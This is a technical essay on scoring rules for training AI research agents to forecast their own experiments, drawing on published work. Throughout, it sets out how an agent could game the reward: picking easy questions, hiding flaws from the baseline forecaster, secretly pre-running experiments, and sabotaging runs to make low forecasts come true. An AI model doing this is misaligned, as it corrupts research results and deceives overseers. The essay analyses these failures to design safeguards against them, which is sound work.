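Another approach gives the forecaster no incentive to influence results. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that learns to assign probabilities to statements by explaining a fixed body of data. The consequences of its predictions never enter the training signal. They call such a predictor disinterested, and contrast it with an agent that chooses its predictions to bring about some outcome.

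The difference lies in the training procedure, since the scoring formula can be the same. If developers train a model with the logarithmic score on experiments that other people have already finished, a forecast of 0.8 still has a stake of 1.39, by the arithmetic above. But the result was in the dataset before the model made its forecast, so the model cannot have changed it, and training cannot favour models for having influenced results. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues rule out any loop in which a model's deployed outputs generate the data that train it, as happens when a research agent is rewarded for forecasting its own experiments.

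A developer could train the forecaster on finished experiments and have a separate system choose and run new ones. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar division, in which explicit code does any goal-directed work, people can audit that code, and the predictor checks it for danger. Their design is still theoretical. Its first stage must sort raw text into established facts and mere claims, and they specify what that stage must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Their safety argument covers only the predictor, not an agent built around it to run experiments.

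## Accurate forecasts of easy experiments

An agent that picks its own experiments can improve its score without getting better at forecasting, by choosing ones with predictable results. If it honestly gives an event probability *q*, its expected Brier penalty is *q*(1 − *q*), which falls from 0.25 at *q* = 0.5 to about 0.01 at *q* = 0.99. An honest agent that works on open questions therefore incurs about 25 times the penalty of one that confirms what is already well known. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.06 over the same range.

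Switching to another strictly proper rule doesn't help. The curve *G* is convex for every such rule, so it is highest at one of its ends, and an honest agent never expects its highest score on the questions it is least sure about.

Splitting the score into calibration and resolution doesn't reveal that the experiments were easy either. Suppose an agent registers five experiments that are certain to succeed and five that are certain to fail, and forecasts 1 for the first five and 0 for the rest. It gets perfect calibration and the highest possible resolution, the same as if the outcomes had been hard to predict.

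Public forecasting platforms have the same problem, because their users choose which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, work out which questions a user should skip. If a forecaster's average Brier penalty is 0.09, any question with a true probability between 0.1 and 0.9 will raise that average in expectation. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability p exactly has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is above 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in that range. A forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 is certain to raise the average, because its penalty is above 0.3² = 0.09 whether or not the event occurs.

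A raw average can thus depend more on the questions than on the forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. Someone who knows only these base rates gets an average penalty of about 0.149. Predicting every rare-event question perfectly would lower it to 0.125. Replacing a dozen of the coin-flip questions with rare-event ones would lower it about as much, with no added skill.

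### How an agent can make its experiments easy

The simplest way for an agent to earn the reward is to predict an obvious result, such as that a trained image classifier will beat random guessing. Proposing a nonsensical method and giving it a 1% chance of success works just as well. A model that has to answer a question and then state its confidence can similarly give a deliberately wrong answer and report zero confidence.

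The agent can also make a real question easier by moving the threshold. Suppose its forecast of method A's lead over method B is a normal distribution with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Registered event | Probability | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B by at least 2 points | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A beats B by any margin | 0.977 | 0.022 |
| A is no more than 1 point worse than B | 0.999 | 0.001 |

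The experiment, its cost and the agent's knowledge are the same in all three rows. Kanke saw how much the threshold can matter when several agents tested the same effect. The event occurred for the agents that had set the threshold at 5 points but not for the one that had set it at 8.

A third way for an agent to raise its reward is to split one question into many, and the effect depends on how the designer combines the scores. If the reward is based on the average penalty, an agent with one hard event at a penalty of 0.25 can add nine easy ones at 0.01 each and lower the average to 0.034. If the reward is based on the sum, every event adds to the total penalty, so the agent does best by registering nothing. A designer might correct that by adding 0.25 to the reward per event, so that a forecast of 0.5 earns zero. Each easy event then earns 0.24, so the agent gains by registering as many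 as it can. Ten events that all depend on one result would earn ten times the reward, although they provide evidence of only one successful prediction.

Finally, if the freeze fails to stop the agent from running the experiment beforehand, its penalty is zero on any question, however hard.

An agent can favor easy experiments without planning to cheat. Even without a reward for forecasting, Kanke's agents tended to write down their most obvious experiments first. Training on a raw Brier score would strengthen this habit.

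### Letting someone else set the questions

If a person or another system assigns the events, the agent can't improve its score by choosing them. Its expected penalty then depends only on its forecasts, so a plain Brier score is adequate.

But choosing experiments is a large part of research, and an agent that only answers assigned questions gets no practice at it. A compromise is to let the agent propose the experiment while an independent forecaster sets the threshold at the value it thinks the result has a 50% chance of exceeding. This prevents the agent from choosing a threshold that makes the prediction easy, but it doesn't make the experiment worth running. If everyone knows that a classifier will score close to 97%, the forecaster will set the threshold at perhaps 97.02%, and the outcome will be hard to predict only because it depends on random noise.

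Another approach lets forecasters choose their questions and corrects the scores for difficulty. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which studied users of the platform Good Judgment Open, subtracted the average score on each question from a user's score and divided by the spread. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a difficulty-adjusted Brier score for ForecastBench, a benchmark with about 500 questions every two weeks. The adjustment subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, so doing well on hard questions counts for more. Difficulty is fairly easy to estimate when hundreds of people have answered the same question, but when an agent has just invented the question, someone has to produce another forecast for comparison.

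### Paying for improvement on a baseline

The relative score does this one event at a time. A baseline, which could be a base rate, another model or a market, gives a probability *b* for the registered event. The agent's reward is its score minus the baseline's score.

By the proof that the Brier score is proper, the baseline forecaster's expected penalty is (*b* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) when the true probability is *q*. Subtracting the expected penalty of an agent that correctly reports *q* leaves

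expected relative score = (*b* − *q*)².

The term *q*(1 − *q*), which made easy questions attractive, is gone. The rule is still strictly proper, as in the earlier example with a fixed baseline of 0.1.

| Question | Baseline forecast | Agent's forecast | Agent's expected Brier penalty | Expected relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foregone conclusion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
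| Open question, some insight | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| The baseline forecaster is badly wrong | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The table assumes the agent's probabilities are correct. If it reports *p* and such events occur with frequency *f*, its expected relative score is (*b* − *f*)² − (*p* − *f*)², which is positive only if *p* is closer to *f* than the baseline forecast *b* is. The events on which the agent disagrees most with the baseline will include many of its own mistakes, so an agent that looks for disagreements will lose reward on those mistakes, as it should.

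A market built on scoring rules works in the same way. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proposes a market in which anyone can replace the current forecast and be paid the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Repeating the old forecast earns nothing, but traders who disagree with it expect to profit by changing it to their own belief. If the market opens at 0.5, one trader moves it to 0.7, another moves it to 0.9, and the event occurs, their logarithmic rewards are ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 and ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25. The 0.7 cancels in the sum, so the sponsor pays ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 in total, however many traders took part.

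The relative score is one step in such a market, with the baseline forecast as the previous price. Hanson notes that the sponsor minimizes its expected cost by opening the market at its own belief, so a careless baseline forecast wastes reward by paying a research agent for predicting what the designer already knew.

Several details can make the scheme fail, and Sempere and Lawsen found most of them on real platforms. If the reward is the *average* relative score, a good forecaster should still skip questions with a small expected gain. Suppose the crowd says 5% and the forecaster knows the event is impossible. Correcting the crowd earns a relative score of only 0.05² = 0.0025, which would lower a good average. Summing the scores removes that problem but brings back the incentive to split questions. If the baseline forecaster is wrong about one result, the agent can register ten events that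 depend on it and be rewarded ten times.

Another mistake is to compare the agent's score with the average score of several forecasters instead of the score of their average forecast. Suppose two baseline forecasters report 0.2 and 0.8. Whatever the outcome, one receives a penalty of 0.04 and the other 0.64, so the average is 0.34. An agent that knows nothing about the experiment can report the midpoint, 0.5, and receive a penalty of 0.25, which is 0.09 better than the baseline. A user could also make the baseline easier to beat by opening fake accounts that forecast badly. A research agent might do the equivalent if the baseline comes from other agents that it can influence.

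### The undisclosed flaw

The most serious weakness is that the agent usually writes the description that the baseline forecaster uses. Suppose the agent registers "method A beats method B by at least 2 points on this test set", but leaves out that its code trains B with a learning rate a hundred times too high. Given only the description, the baseline forecaster predicts 0.5. The agent predicts 0.95, because B will hardly learn anything at that learning rate. The agent's expected relative score is (0.5 − 0.95)² = 0.2025.

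That reward is five times what the agent would earn for honestly moving from 0.5 to 0.7 on an open question. If it disclosed the learning rate, the baseline forecast would rise to about 0.95 and the reward would fall to zero. The relative score therefore gives the agent a reason to write vague registrations, and even to introduce flaws that only it knows about. An agent that runs its own experiments could also widen its gap with the baseline by steering the result. Sempere and Lawsen describe a milder version of this problem among people, where contests that reward comparative accuracy discourage participants from sharing information, and they note that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open have blank comments.

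One safeguard is to show the baseline forecaster the code and settings as well as the description, but this helps only to the extent that the forecaster can find flaws in code, which takes time and sometimes fails. A better safeguard is to have a separate executor build the experiment from the registration alone. Settings that the agent left out of the registration then can't affect the result, and the baseline forecaster can see any harmful ones that it included.

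Kanke's evaluation had such executors. A fresh copy of the same model, shown only the seed paper and the registrations, forecast the results about as well as the agent that designed the experiments. If that copy had been the baseline, the agent's score relative to it would have averaged about zero. That may be the right reward for an agent that knows nothing extra, but it leaves very little signal for training. A weaker baseline provides more signal but also gives more undeserved reward.

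### Paying for the work of finding out

The relative score rewards an agent for knowing more than the baseline forecaster, but the reward may be too small to make learning worthwhile. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that every proper scoring rule gives an expert a reason to report honestly, but some rules more strongly encourage the expert to first seek out information that takes effort to gather. Economists and computer scientists have looked for the rules that encourage this most.

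Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, consider a forecaster who can either report a publicly known prior or make an effort and report a better-informed belief. They look for the proper scoring rule that maximises the expected gain in score from making the effort, with every score between 0 and 1. Without such a limit, the designer could increase the incentive indefinitely by scaling up all the scores.

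The best rule has a V-shaped curve for the honest forecaster's expected score, with the point of the V at the prior. With a prior of 0.5, this amounts to paying 1 for a correct guess about whether the event will occur and 0 for a wrong one. With a prior of 0.8, the rule looks like this:

| Forecast | Score if the event occurs | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Below 0.8 | 0.375 | 1 |

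A forecaster who has learned nothing has an expected score of 0.5 either way. The highest score goes to someone who correctly doubts an event that most people expected. Li and colleagues developed the theory for peer grading, where such a rule gives students the most credit for spotting rare mistakes.

The improvement over the Brier score can be large. Suppose a small pilot study would move the agent's belief from 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability. The pilot reduces the expected penalty under the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24, a gain of 0.01. It raises the expected score under the V-shaped rule from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of 0.1. If the agent loses 0.05 points for the pilot's computing time, it will run the pilot only under the V-shaped rule.

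But the V-shaped rule scores a forecast only by which side of the prior it falls on, so an agent that believes 0.6 can report 0.99 without lowering its expected score. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule restores the incentive to report exact beliefs, but a small amount gives only a small incentive. A designer who wants usable probabilities therefore has to give up some of the encouragement to investigate.

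Their result on multiple questions is also relevant to an agent that registers many events. The usual practice of scoring each event separately and adding up the scores can give an incentive *n* times weaker than the best rule when there are *n* events. They get within a constant factor of the best rule by scoring the forecaster only on the event where it expects to do best. The forecaster gains nothing by choosing an event that everyone already considers certain, because the point of the V is at the prior.

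Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, drop the assumption that the designer knows how informative the forecaster's evidence will be. They maximise the worst-case gain across a set of possibilities, and limit the honest forecaster's expected score instead of each individual score, which allows the logarithmic score. The best rule then depends on the evidence. Among smooth rules, the quadratic (Brier) rule is best in one general setting where the forecaster can keep collecting evidence and each new piece moves the forecast less than the last, while the logarithmic rule is best when the evidence consists of repeated tosses of a coin with unknown bias. Both scores are therefore reasonable defaults for an agent that gathers evidence gradually.

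Both papers assume that someone else sets the question and that the designer knows the prior, or at least the range of possibilities. A research agent that picks the experiment and writes its description can influence both. If it can make the prior look like 0.5 when it already knows the probability is 0.95, it is rewarded for effort it never made.

An agent can also exploit these rules by secretly running the registered experiment before it forecasts the result. The rules give the largest rewards for the evidence that changes beliefs most, and no evidence changes them more than the result itself. Under the rule for a prior of 0.5, a secret run raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, the largest possible gain. A pilot study on a small model is good scientific practice and a secret full run defeats the purpose of forecasting, but the scoring rule rewards the information from both. The designer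 therefore has to limit what the agent may run before it commits to a forecast.

### Paying for surprise

A different remedy is to reward experiments whose results change someone's mind. The best-known example is *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), a system that is given a dataset but no research question. A language model proposes hypotheses and writes code to test them, and the system pursues the lines of inquiry that have produced surprising results, using a measure called Bayesian surprise.

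To calculate the surprise, the system asks the model many times whether a hypothesis is true, first without the experimental results and then with them. Suppose it asks ten times at each stage, and eight of the first ten answers are "true" but none of the second ten are. Starting with one "true" and one "false" and adding the first ten answers gives a prior distribution over the hypothesis's probability of being true, with a mean of 9/12 = 0.75. Adding the ten later "false" answers gives a posterior with a mean of 9/22 ≈ 0.41. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. It counts only if the mean crosses 0.5, which excludes cases where the model merely becomes more confident in its original answer.

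Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprising results than other search methods. Raters with graduate degrees in science and engineering were surprised by 67% of the findings that came from the Bayesian measure, but only 11% of those found by asking the model directly whether a result was surprising. This is good evidence that changes in a model's beliefs are related to human expectations. The raters did not find the results any more interesting or useful than those from the other rewards, so surprise alone doesn't identify important experiments.

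Rewarding surprise in training would have the opposite fault to rewarding accuracy. Suppose an experiment settles the question, so that the agent's belief moves from *p* to the outcome *x*, which is 1 or 0. If surprise is measured by the squared change in belief, it equals (*x* − *p*)², which is the Brier penalty. A reward for surprise is then the Brier reward with its sign reversed, and adding the two in equal parts would always give zero.

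An honest agent rewarded for its own surprise would choose coin flips, which have an expected reward of 0.25 but teach nothing. A dishonest agent that believes a hypothesis is 90% likely to be true but reports 0% would have an expected reward of 0.9. Faulty experiments would also raise the reward, since bugs often produce surprising results. AutoDiscovery uses surprise only to guide its search and does not train the model on it, so the model could not have learned to exploit the reward in these ways. Two annotators judged about 98% of a sample of its experiments valid, though the sample came from a single dataset.

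Even without training, AutoDiscovery can count essentially the same discovery as a surprise repeatedly, because it gets every prior from the same unchanged model. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, asked experts in neuroscience and social science to compare supposedly surprising findings with similar earlier ones. The experts judged that earlier findings had already largely implied 13 of 44 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. When the model was given the 25 most similar earlier results before stating its prior, the number of surprises fell by 37%.

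Correcting the reward in this way did not improve the search, which found almost the same number of real surprises. Changing how the system chose hypotheses produced about 31% more surprises by the stricter measure. The system discarded duplicates and hypotheses whose answers were already suggested by earlier results, and it favoured hypotheses unlike any it had tested. The team warns that this filtering may also discard hypotheses worth revisiting.

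It is safer to reward an agent for results that surprise another forecaster than for results that surprise the agent itself. The relative score, (*x* − *b*)² − (*x* − *p*)², is the baseline forecaster's squared surprise minus the agent's, so it rewards the agent for expecting results that the baseline forecaster did not. The agent gains nothing by pretending to be ignorant, but it can still raise its score by withholding information from the baseline forecaster.

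### A borderline case

A question is easy if any competent forecaster with a full description of the experiment would be about as confident as the agent. A forecast is skilled if the agent has worked out something that others with the same material have not. The Brier score is the same for both, and some cases are hard to classify even with a baseline to compare against.

Suppose a paper reports that method A beats method B by 5 points. The agent reads the public code and notices that some of the test examples are also in A's training data. It registers the event "with the overlapping examples removed, A still beats B by at least 2 points" and gives it a probability of 0.05. Forecasters who know only the paper say 0.8. The agent's expected relative score is 0.75² = 0.56, higher than for the hidden learning rate. It is unclear whether this experiment counts as easy, because the agent is almost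 certain of the result but scores well only because it found a flaw that the other forecasters don't know about.

The forecast based on the flaw shows skill, because the flaw was in public material and anyone could have found it. The agent chose the learning rate itself, and nobody else could have known it until the agent disclosed it. A designer can tell the two cases apart by giving the baseline forecaster everything needed to run the experiment and checking whether the gap between the agent's forecast and the baseline remains. In the learning-rate case, the baseline forecast should then rise to about 0.95, which would eliminate the reward.

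The same test is unfair to the agent in the case of the overlapping examples, however, because the registration mentions the overlap and so reveals the agent's discovery. A baseline forecaster who reads it may drop to 0.1, which leaves the agent an expected reward of 0.0025 for valuable work. The designer could instead ask the baseline forecaster a neutral question before it sees the registration: would A beat B by 2 points if no test example appeared in the training data? If the forecaster has the paper, the code and a reasonable amount of time and still says 0.8, it has missed something that the agent found.

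The agent should get the reward only once. If it registers forecasts of the same overlap on five more test sets, they will be just as accurate, but most of the insight will already be public. Unless the baseline forecaster has been given the first result, each of the five will earn nearly as much as the first.

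## Forecasts that the agent makes come true

An agent that can influence its experiments does not need easy questions to forecast well. It can predict a result and then bring that result about. A self-fulfilling prediction is a forecast that is accurate because the forecaster, or the forecast itself, influenced the result. A research agent can make one in three ways:

- Other people or systems read the forecast and act on it. A laboratory that sees a 10% chance of success may give the experiment its oldest equipment and stop after one failed run.
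- The agent runs the experiment. It can leave a bug in the code, stop training early or choose bad settings.
- The agent analyses the data or decides the outcome. Suppose method A's lead over method B in five runs is 2.6, 2.4, 2.2, 2.1 and 0.2 points, and the registered event is an average lead of at least 2. The average is 1.9, but it rises to 2.3 if the agent discards the last run as a malfunction. Either choice is defensible. An agent that forecast 0.8 earns 0.60 more by discarding the run, and one that forecast 0.2 earns 0.60 more by keeping it.

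### Why failure is the cheaper prediction

Suppose an agent believes that a method has a 0.6 chance of success. If it forecasts 0.6, its expected Brier reward is −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. If it instead forecasts 0 and then lets the experiment fail, its reward is 0, the highest possible. Forecasting 1 and guaranteeing success would earn the same reward, so the agent does best by choosing whichever result is easier to guarantee.

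Few agents will have complete control over the outcome, but an agent might be able to move the probability of success anywhere within some range and then report the new probability honestly. Because the curve *G* is convex, the agent's expected score is highest at one end of the range, which under the Brier score is the end further from 0.5. A week of tuning might raise the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8, giving an expected penalty of 0.16. Putting a wrong sign in the code takes a second and might lower the chance to 0.02, giving a smaller expected penalty of 0.02.

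Failure is usually easier to produce than success, because a method works only if the idea, the data, the code and the settings are all sound. Rewarding forecasts can therefore lead to false null results, in which an agent reports that a method doesn't work without having tested it fairly. False nulls are hard to notice because most new methods fail anyway and few people repeat a failed experiment.

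An agent that has already fixed an honest forecast of 0.6 scores 0.20 better if the experiment succeeds, so it has no reason to sabotage the experiment. Sabotage improves the score when the agent chooses its forecast and how to run the experiment together. The agent doesn't need to plan this deliberately. Over thousands of training attempts, it will sometimes happen to combine a low forecast with careless code. Those attempts score well, so training makes the combination more common. Meanwhile, the agent's record will look excellent, with good calibration and high resolution.

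### When the forecast itself shifts the result

Most of the theory concerns forecasts that people react to, which researchers call performative. Oesterheld and colleagues write *f*(*p*) for the probability of the event once the forecaster has reported *p*. They count a report as honest if it is a fixed point, *f*(*p*) = *p*, which means that it is still accurate after people have reacted to it.

In their example of a possible bank run, the probability of a run after a report of *p* is

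*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, where the expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster that has to be accurate would therefore prefer to forecast 0.1 or 0.9 rather than 0.6. If it doesn't have to be accurate, it can do better still by predicting a run with certainty, which raises the probability of a run to 0.946 and lowers the expected penalty to 0.054. This forecast scores best even though it slightly overstates the probability of a run and does harm by making one more likely.

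The slope of the expected reward shows why this happens. Under a proper rule, a forecaster who reports *p* expects to earn the height of the tangent at *f*(*p*), which is *G*(*p*) + *G*′(*p*)(*f*(*p*) − *p*). As the report rises, this amount changes at the rate

*G*″(*p*)(*f*(*p*) − *p*) + *G*′(*p*)*f*′(*p*).

At a fixed point the first term is zero. The second term is the stake multiplied by the forecast's influence, *f*′(*p*), which is how fast the probability changes with the report. Unless the stake or the influence is zero, the forecaster gains by shading its report a little. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the influence varies smoothly and randomly enough, the best report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point, for any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule.

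Setting the rate to zero gives the size of the error:

error = influence × stake ÷ curvature of *G*,

ignoring signs. For the Brier score the curvature is 2 everywhere, so the error is the influence times the distance of the report from 0.5. Suppose the only fixed point is 0.8 and the probability moves by a fifth as much as the report. The best report is then 0.9, the probability becomes 0.82, and the error is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The expected penalty falls from 0.160 to 0.154. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random patterns of influence, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average error of 0.10, measured as the distance between the reported and the resulting probabilities.

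For a yes-or-no event, a designer who can put a limit on the influence can make the error as small as desired by choosing a curve whose slope is small compared with its curvature everywhere. If *G*(*p*) = exp(*Kp*), the slope divided by the curvature is 1/*K* at every point. With an influence of a fifth and *K* = 20, the error never exceeds 0.01. But the same small misreport then lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much near 0.75 as near 0.25, and a model trained on such a rule would learn very little about the lower probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with this accuracy has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and for weak influence the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the influence.

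The more favourable theorem applies to research agents because registered events have only two outcomes. It doesn't help against sabotage, because an agent that breaks its experiment and forecasts 0 has reported a fixed point, which counts as perfectly honest by this standard.

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider changing the training procedure instead of the scoring rule. The forecaster repeatedly adjusts its report towards the observed frequencies and treats them as given, so it isn't rewarded for influencing them. Under suitable conditions, this process settles at a fixed point that depends on where it started, not on which fixed point is easiest to predict. A developer could do this with a research agent by training only its forecasts on the outcomes and keeping the forecast score out of the reward for running experiments. The developer would then need another way to reward careful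 experimental work.

### Fining exaggerated forecasts

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the same kind of model. The expert pays a fine if an audit finds a misreport, which is more likely the further the report is from the original probability.

In the example with a fixed point of 0.8 and an influence of a fifth, the best report without audits is 0.9. If the expected fine is *A*/2 times the squared distance between the report and the fixed point, Chan's formula for the Brier score gives a best report of 0.8 + 0.12/(1.2 + *A*). This is 0.85 when *A* = 1.2 and 0.81 when *A* = 10.8. Very small exaggerations are almost never detected, and as the distance shrinks, the expected fine falls with its square while the gain falls only in proportion to it. No finite fine therefore brings the best report down to 0.80. Chan proves that the same is true of every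 strictly proper rule in the model, unless the original probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

The direction of the misreport depends on how people react to the forecast. Chan also models partly self-defeating forecasts, such as a near-certain prediction of victory that leads a candidate's supporters to stay at home. In that case, experts do best to report a probability closer to 0.5 than the one they believe.

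Chan proposes paying a fixed sum instead of scoring the forecast, with audits as the only incentive. An honest report then earns the most because it minimises the fine. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm, and that the model assumes an auditor who can tell how far a report is from the true probability. The first problem is manageable in training, where a developer can subtract the fine from the reward. The assumption about the auditor is a serious problem, because a laboratory that knew the true probability would not need a forecast.

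### When a laboratory acts on the forecasts

Making a forecast conditional on how people respond to it can stop it from influencing its own accuracy. Boeken and colleagues describe policymakers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 0.5. If distancing prevents the cases and they occur without it, no single forecast can be right, but separate forecasts for each policy can be. A research agent's registration can make its forecast conditional in the same way by specifying the equipment, computing time and number of runs. The forecast then applies to that procedure, whatever the laboratory decides to do after reading it.

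Conditional forecasts create a new problem if the laboratory uses them to choose what to run. Suppose it can run only one of two experiments and picks the one with the higher forecast. The first has a 0.5 chance of success and the second 0.25. If the agent forecasts honestly, the laboratory runs the first, and the agent's expected Brier reward is −0.25. If the agent instead reports 0.2 for the first, the laboratory runs the second, and the expected reward rises to about −0.19. Nobody tests the false forecast, because the laboratory never runs the first experiment. Boeken and colleagues, who adapt these numbers from earlier work, prove that no ordinary scoring rule gives the right incentive for every way a decision might depend on the forecasts, apart from trivial rules such as a constant reward.

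They propose removing the part of the Brier penalty that comes from unpredictability, the term *q*(1 − *q*). If the laboratory repeats the experiment, it can estimate that term and subtract it. Two runs are enough:

| Results of the two runs | Penalty for a forecast of *p* |
|---|---|
| Both succeed | (1 − *p*)² |
| Both fail | *p*² |
| One succeeds and one fails | *p*² − *p* |

For independent runs, the expected penalty is (*p* − *q*)². An honest agent expects a penalty of zero whether the chance of success is 0.6 or 0, so it gains nothing by wrecking the experiment.

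The correction works only when the runs differ by chance. An agent often forecasts 0.6 because it doesn't know whether the method works, even though the method would give the same result every time. Both runs then agree, the table reduces to the ordinary Brier penalty, and sabotage still gains the agent 0.24. The correction therefore suits experiments with a lot of random variation, such as small trials or unstable training runs, but it can't remove an agent's incentive to replace an unknown result with a known one.

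A forecaster may also have its own stake in the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and a weather forecaster whose relative owns the hall. The solution is a payment that, added to the forecaster's private benefit, forms a proper scoring rule. Setting this payment requires knowing the benefit. The designer of a research agent knows what else the training rewards, such as a grade for the finished paper, and can correct for it, but habits left over from earlier training are much harder to quantify.

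### Giving the forecaster a share in the outcome

Another line of work designs rules under which a forecaster never gains by causing a bad outcome. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call these rules principal-aligned, where the principal is whoever asks for the forecast. The problems they want to prevent include a market on terrorist attacks that gives traders a reason to commit one. They characterise all the proper rules of this kind and find that, with *n* agents, the principal may have to pay on the order of *n* times as much as without the restriction.

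If the principal wants the event to occur, such a rule needs a stake that is never negative. Adding a bonus of 1 for success to the Brier reward achieves this by changing the stake from 2*p* − 1 to 2*p*. An agent that believes success has a probability of 0.6, and reports that honestly, then expects a reward of 0.36, while an agent that forecasts 0 and forces a failure earns 0. However, an agent that forecasts 1 and fakes a success now earns 1, so the gain from faking a success instead of forecasting honestly rises from 0.24 to 0.64.

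Research, however, has no bad outcome in this sense. A sound null result is as good as a sound positive one, and the laboratory wants to prevent corrupted experiments, which may produce either. A rule that never rewards pushing the result in either direction must have a stake of zero at every forecast, and no strictly proper rule does.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, considers an expert who recommends an action to a principal and predicts what will happen if the principal takes it. In the paper's version of the Brier rule, an honest forecast earns 1 if the outcome is certain and 0.25 on average if four outcomes are equally likely. An expert scored this way will therefore recommend an action that is certain to turn out badly over the best action, if the best action's outcome is uncertain.

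They prove that a proper rule for this setting can strictly reward honesty only about the outcome's expected value to the principal, not about the probability of any particular result. Every such rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project, which pay in proportion to the value obtained. If the price rises with each share, the expert buys until the price reaches what a share is worth, and so reveals the expected value. With several experts, the principal must also forbid short-selling, since a short-seller profits when the project fails. Boeken and colleagues find that the principal can also reward honesty about probabilities if the best action is always better than the others by at least a known margin. The principal does this by adding a proper score too small to outweigh that margin.

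The effect of giving a research agent shares depends on how the laboratory measures value. If it measures value by whether the method succeeds, a share is another bonus for positive results. Shares would give the agent the right incentive if value meant a true and useful finding, whether positive or null, but the laboratory may not know that value for years.

### Competition between forecasters

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) uses at least two forecasters to avoid having to put a value on outcomes. Each forecaster's reward is its own score under a proper scoring rule minus the average score of its rivals, so the rewards add up to zero. A forecaster can't change its rivals' reports, so it still does best by being honest about the action the principal takes. Steering the principal towards a more predictable action raises its rivals' scores as much as its own.

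Hudson's main theorem adds the rule that the principal believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that then looks best. In every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own reports, the principal takes the truly best action and every forecaster describes it honestly. The proof uses the fact that every forecaster expects a score of zero in equilibrium. If a forecaster oversells a poor action and the principal takes it, a rival can score above zero by describing that action correctly. If a forecaster undersells the best action, a rival can score above zero by describing it honestly and getting it chosen. Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with these properties must be zero-sum.

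The experiment is small, with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialised neural network supplies the true probabilities. Hudson trained models to predict the outcomes and deliberately let the training signal pass through the effect of the predictions on the principal's choice. Ordinary training produced the best accuracy on the actions taken, because the models steered the principal towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the principal's results levelled off. Both kept improving with the zero-sum score. Zero-sum training also undid steering that a model had already learned, and worked fastest when two slightly different predictions from the same model competed.

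The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. Hudson's experiment relaxes this assumption a little, but it includes nothing like an agent that secretly damages its own experiment. A rival forecaster can't know about such damage, so it wouldn't know the same probabilities as the agent.

The relative score has the same weakness. Subtracting the baseline forecaster's score changes the stake from 2*p* − 1 to 2(*p* − *b*), where *b* is the baseline forecast. An agent that agrees with the baseline has no stake, and one that forecasts 0.7 against a baseline of 0.6 has a stake of 0.20 instead of 0.40. This is a clear improvement when the agent forecasts first and considers cheating later.

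An agent that plans ahead can do much better by disagreeing with the baseline forecast. If the baseline is 0.6, the agent can forecast 0 and make the experiment fail. Its penalty is then 0 and the baseline forecaster's is 0.6² = 0.36, so the agent's reward is the difference, 0.36.

| Baseline forecast | Relative score for forecasting 0 and forcing a failure | Relative score for forecasting 1 and forcing a success | Gain from either under the plain Brier score |
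|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The table assumes that the baseline forecast is correct, so an honest agent would have a relative score of zero. Under the plain Brier score, an agent gains the most from cheating on open questions. Under the relative score, it gains the most when its result contradicts what nearly everyone expects, for instance when it makes a well-established method appear not to work. Such errors are damaging, although other researchers are more likely to check them. The relative score corrects the incentive to choose easy experiments, but it can increase the reward for sabotage if the agent controls the result.

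### Taking the result out of the agent's hands

Since no scoring formula solves the problem, the laboratory has to limit what the agent can do. The most direct safeguard is to have a separate executor, who has not seen the forecast, run the experiment, as in Kanke's evaluation. The agent then can't damage a run or choose which runs to discard.

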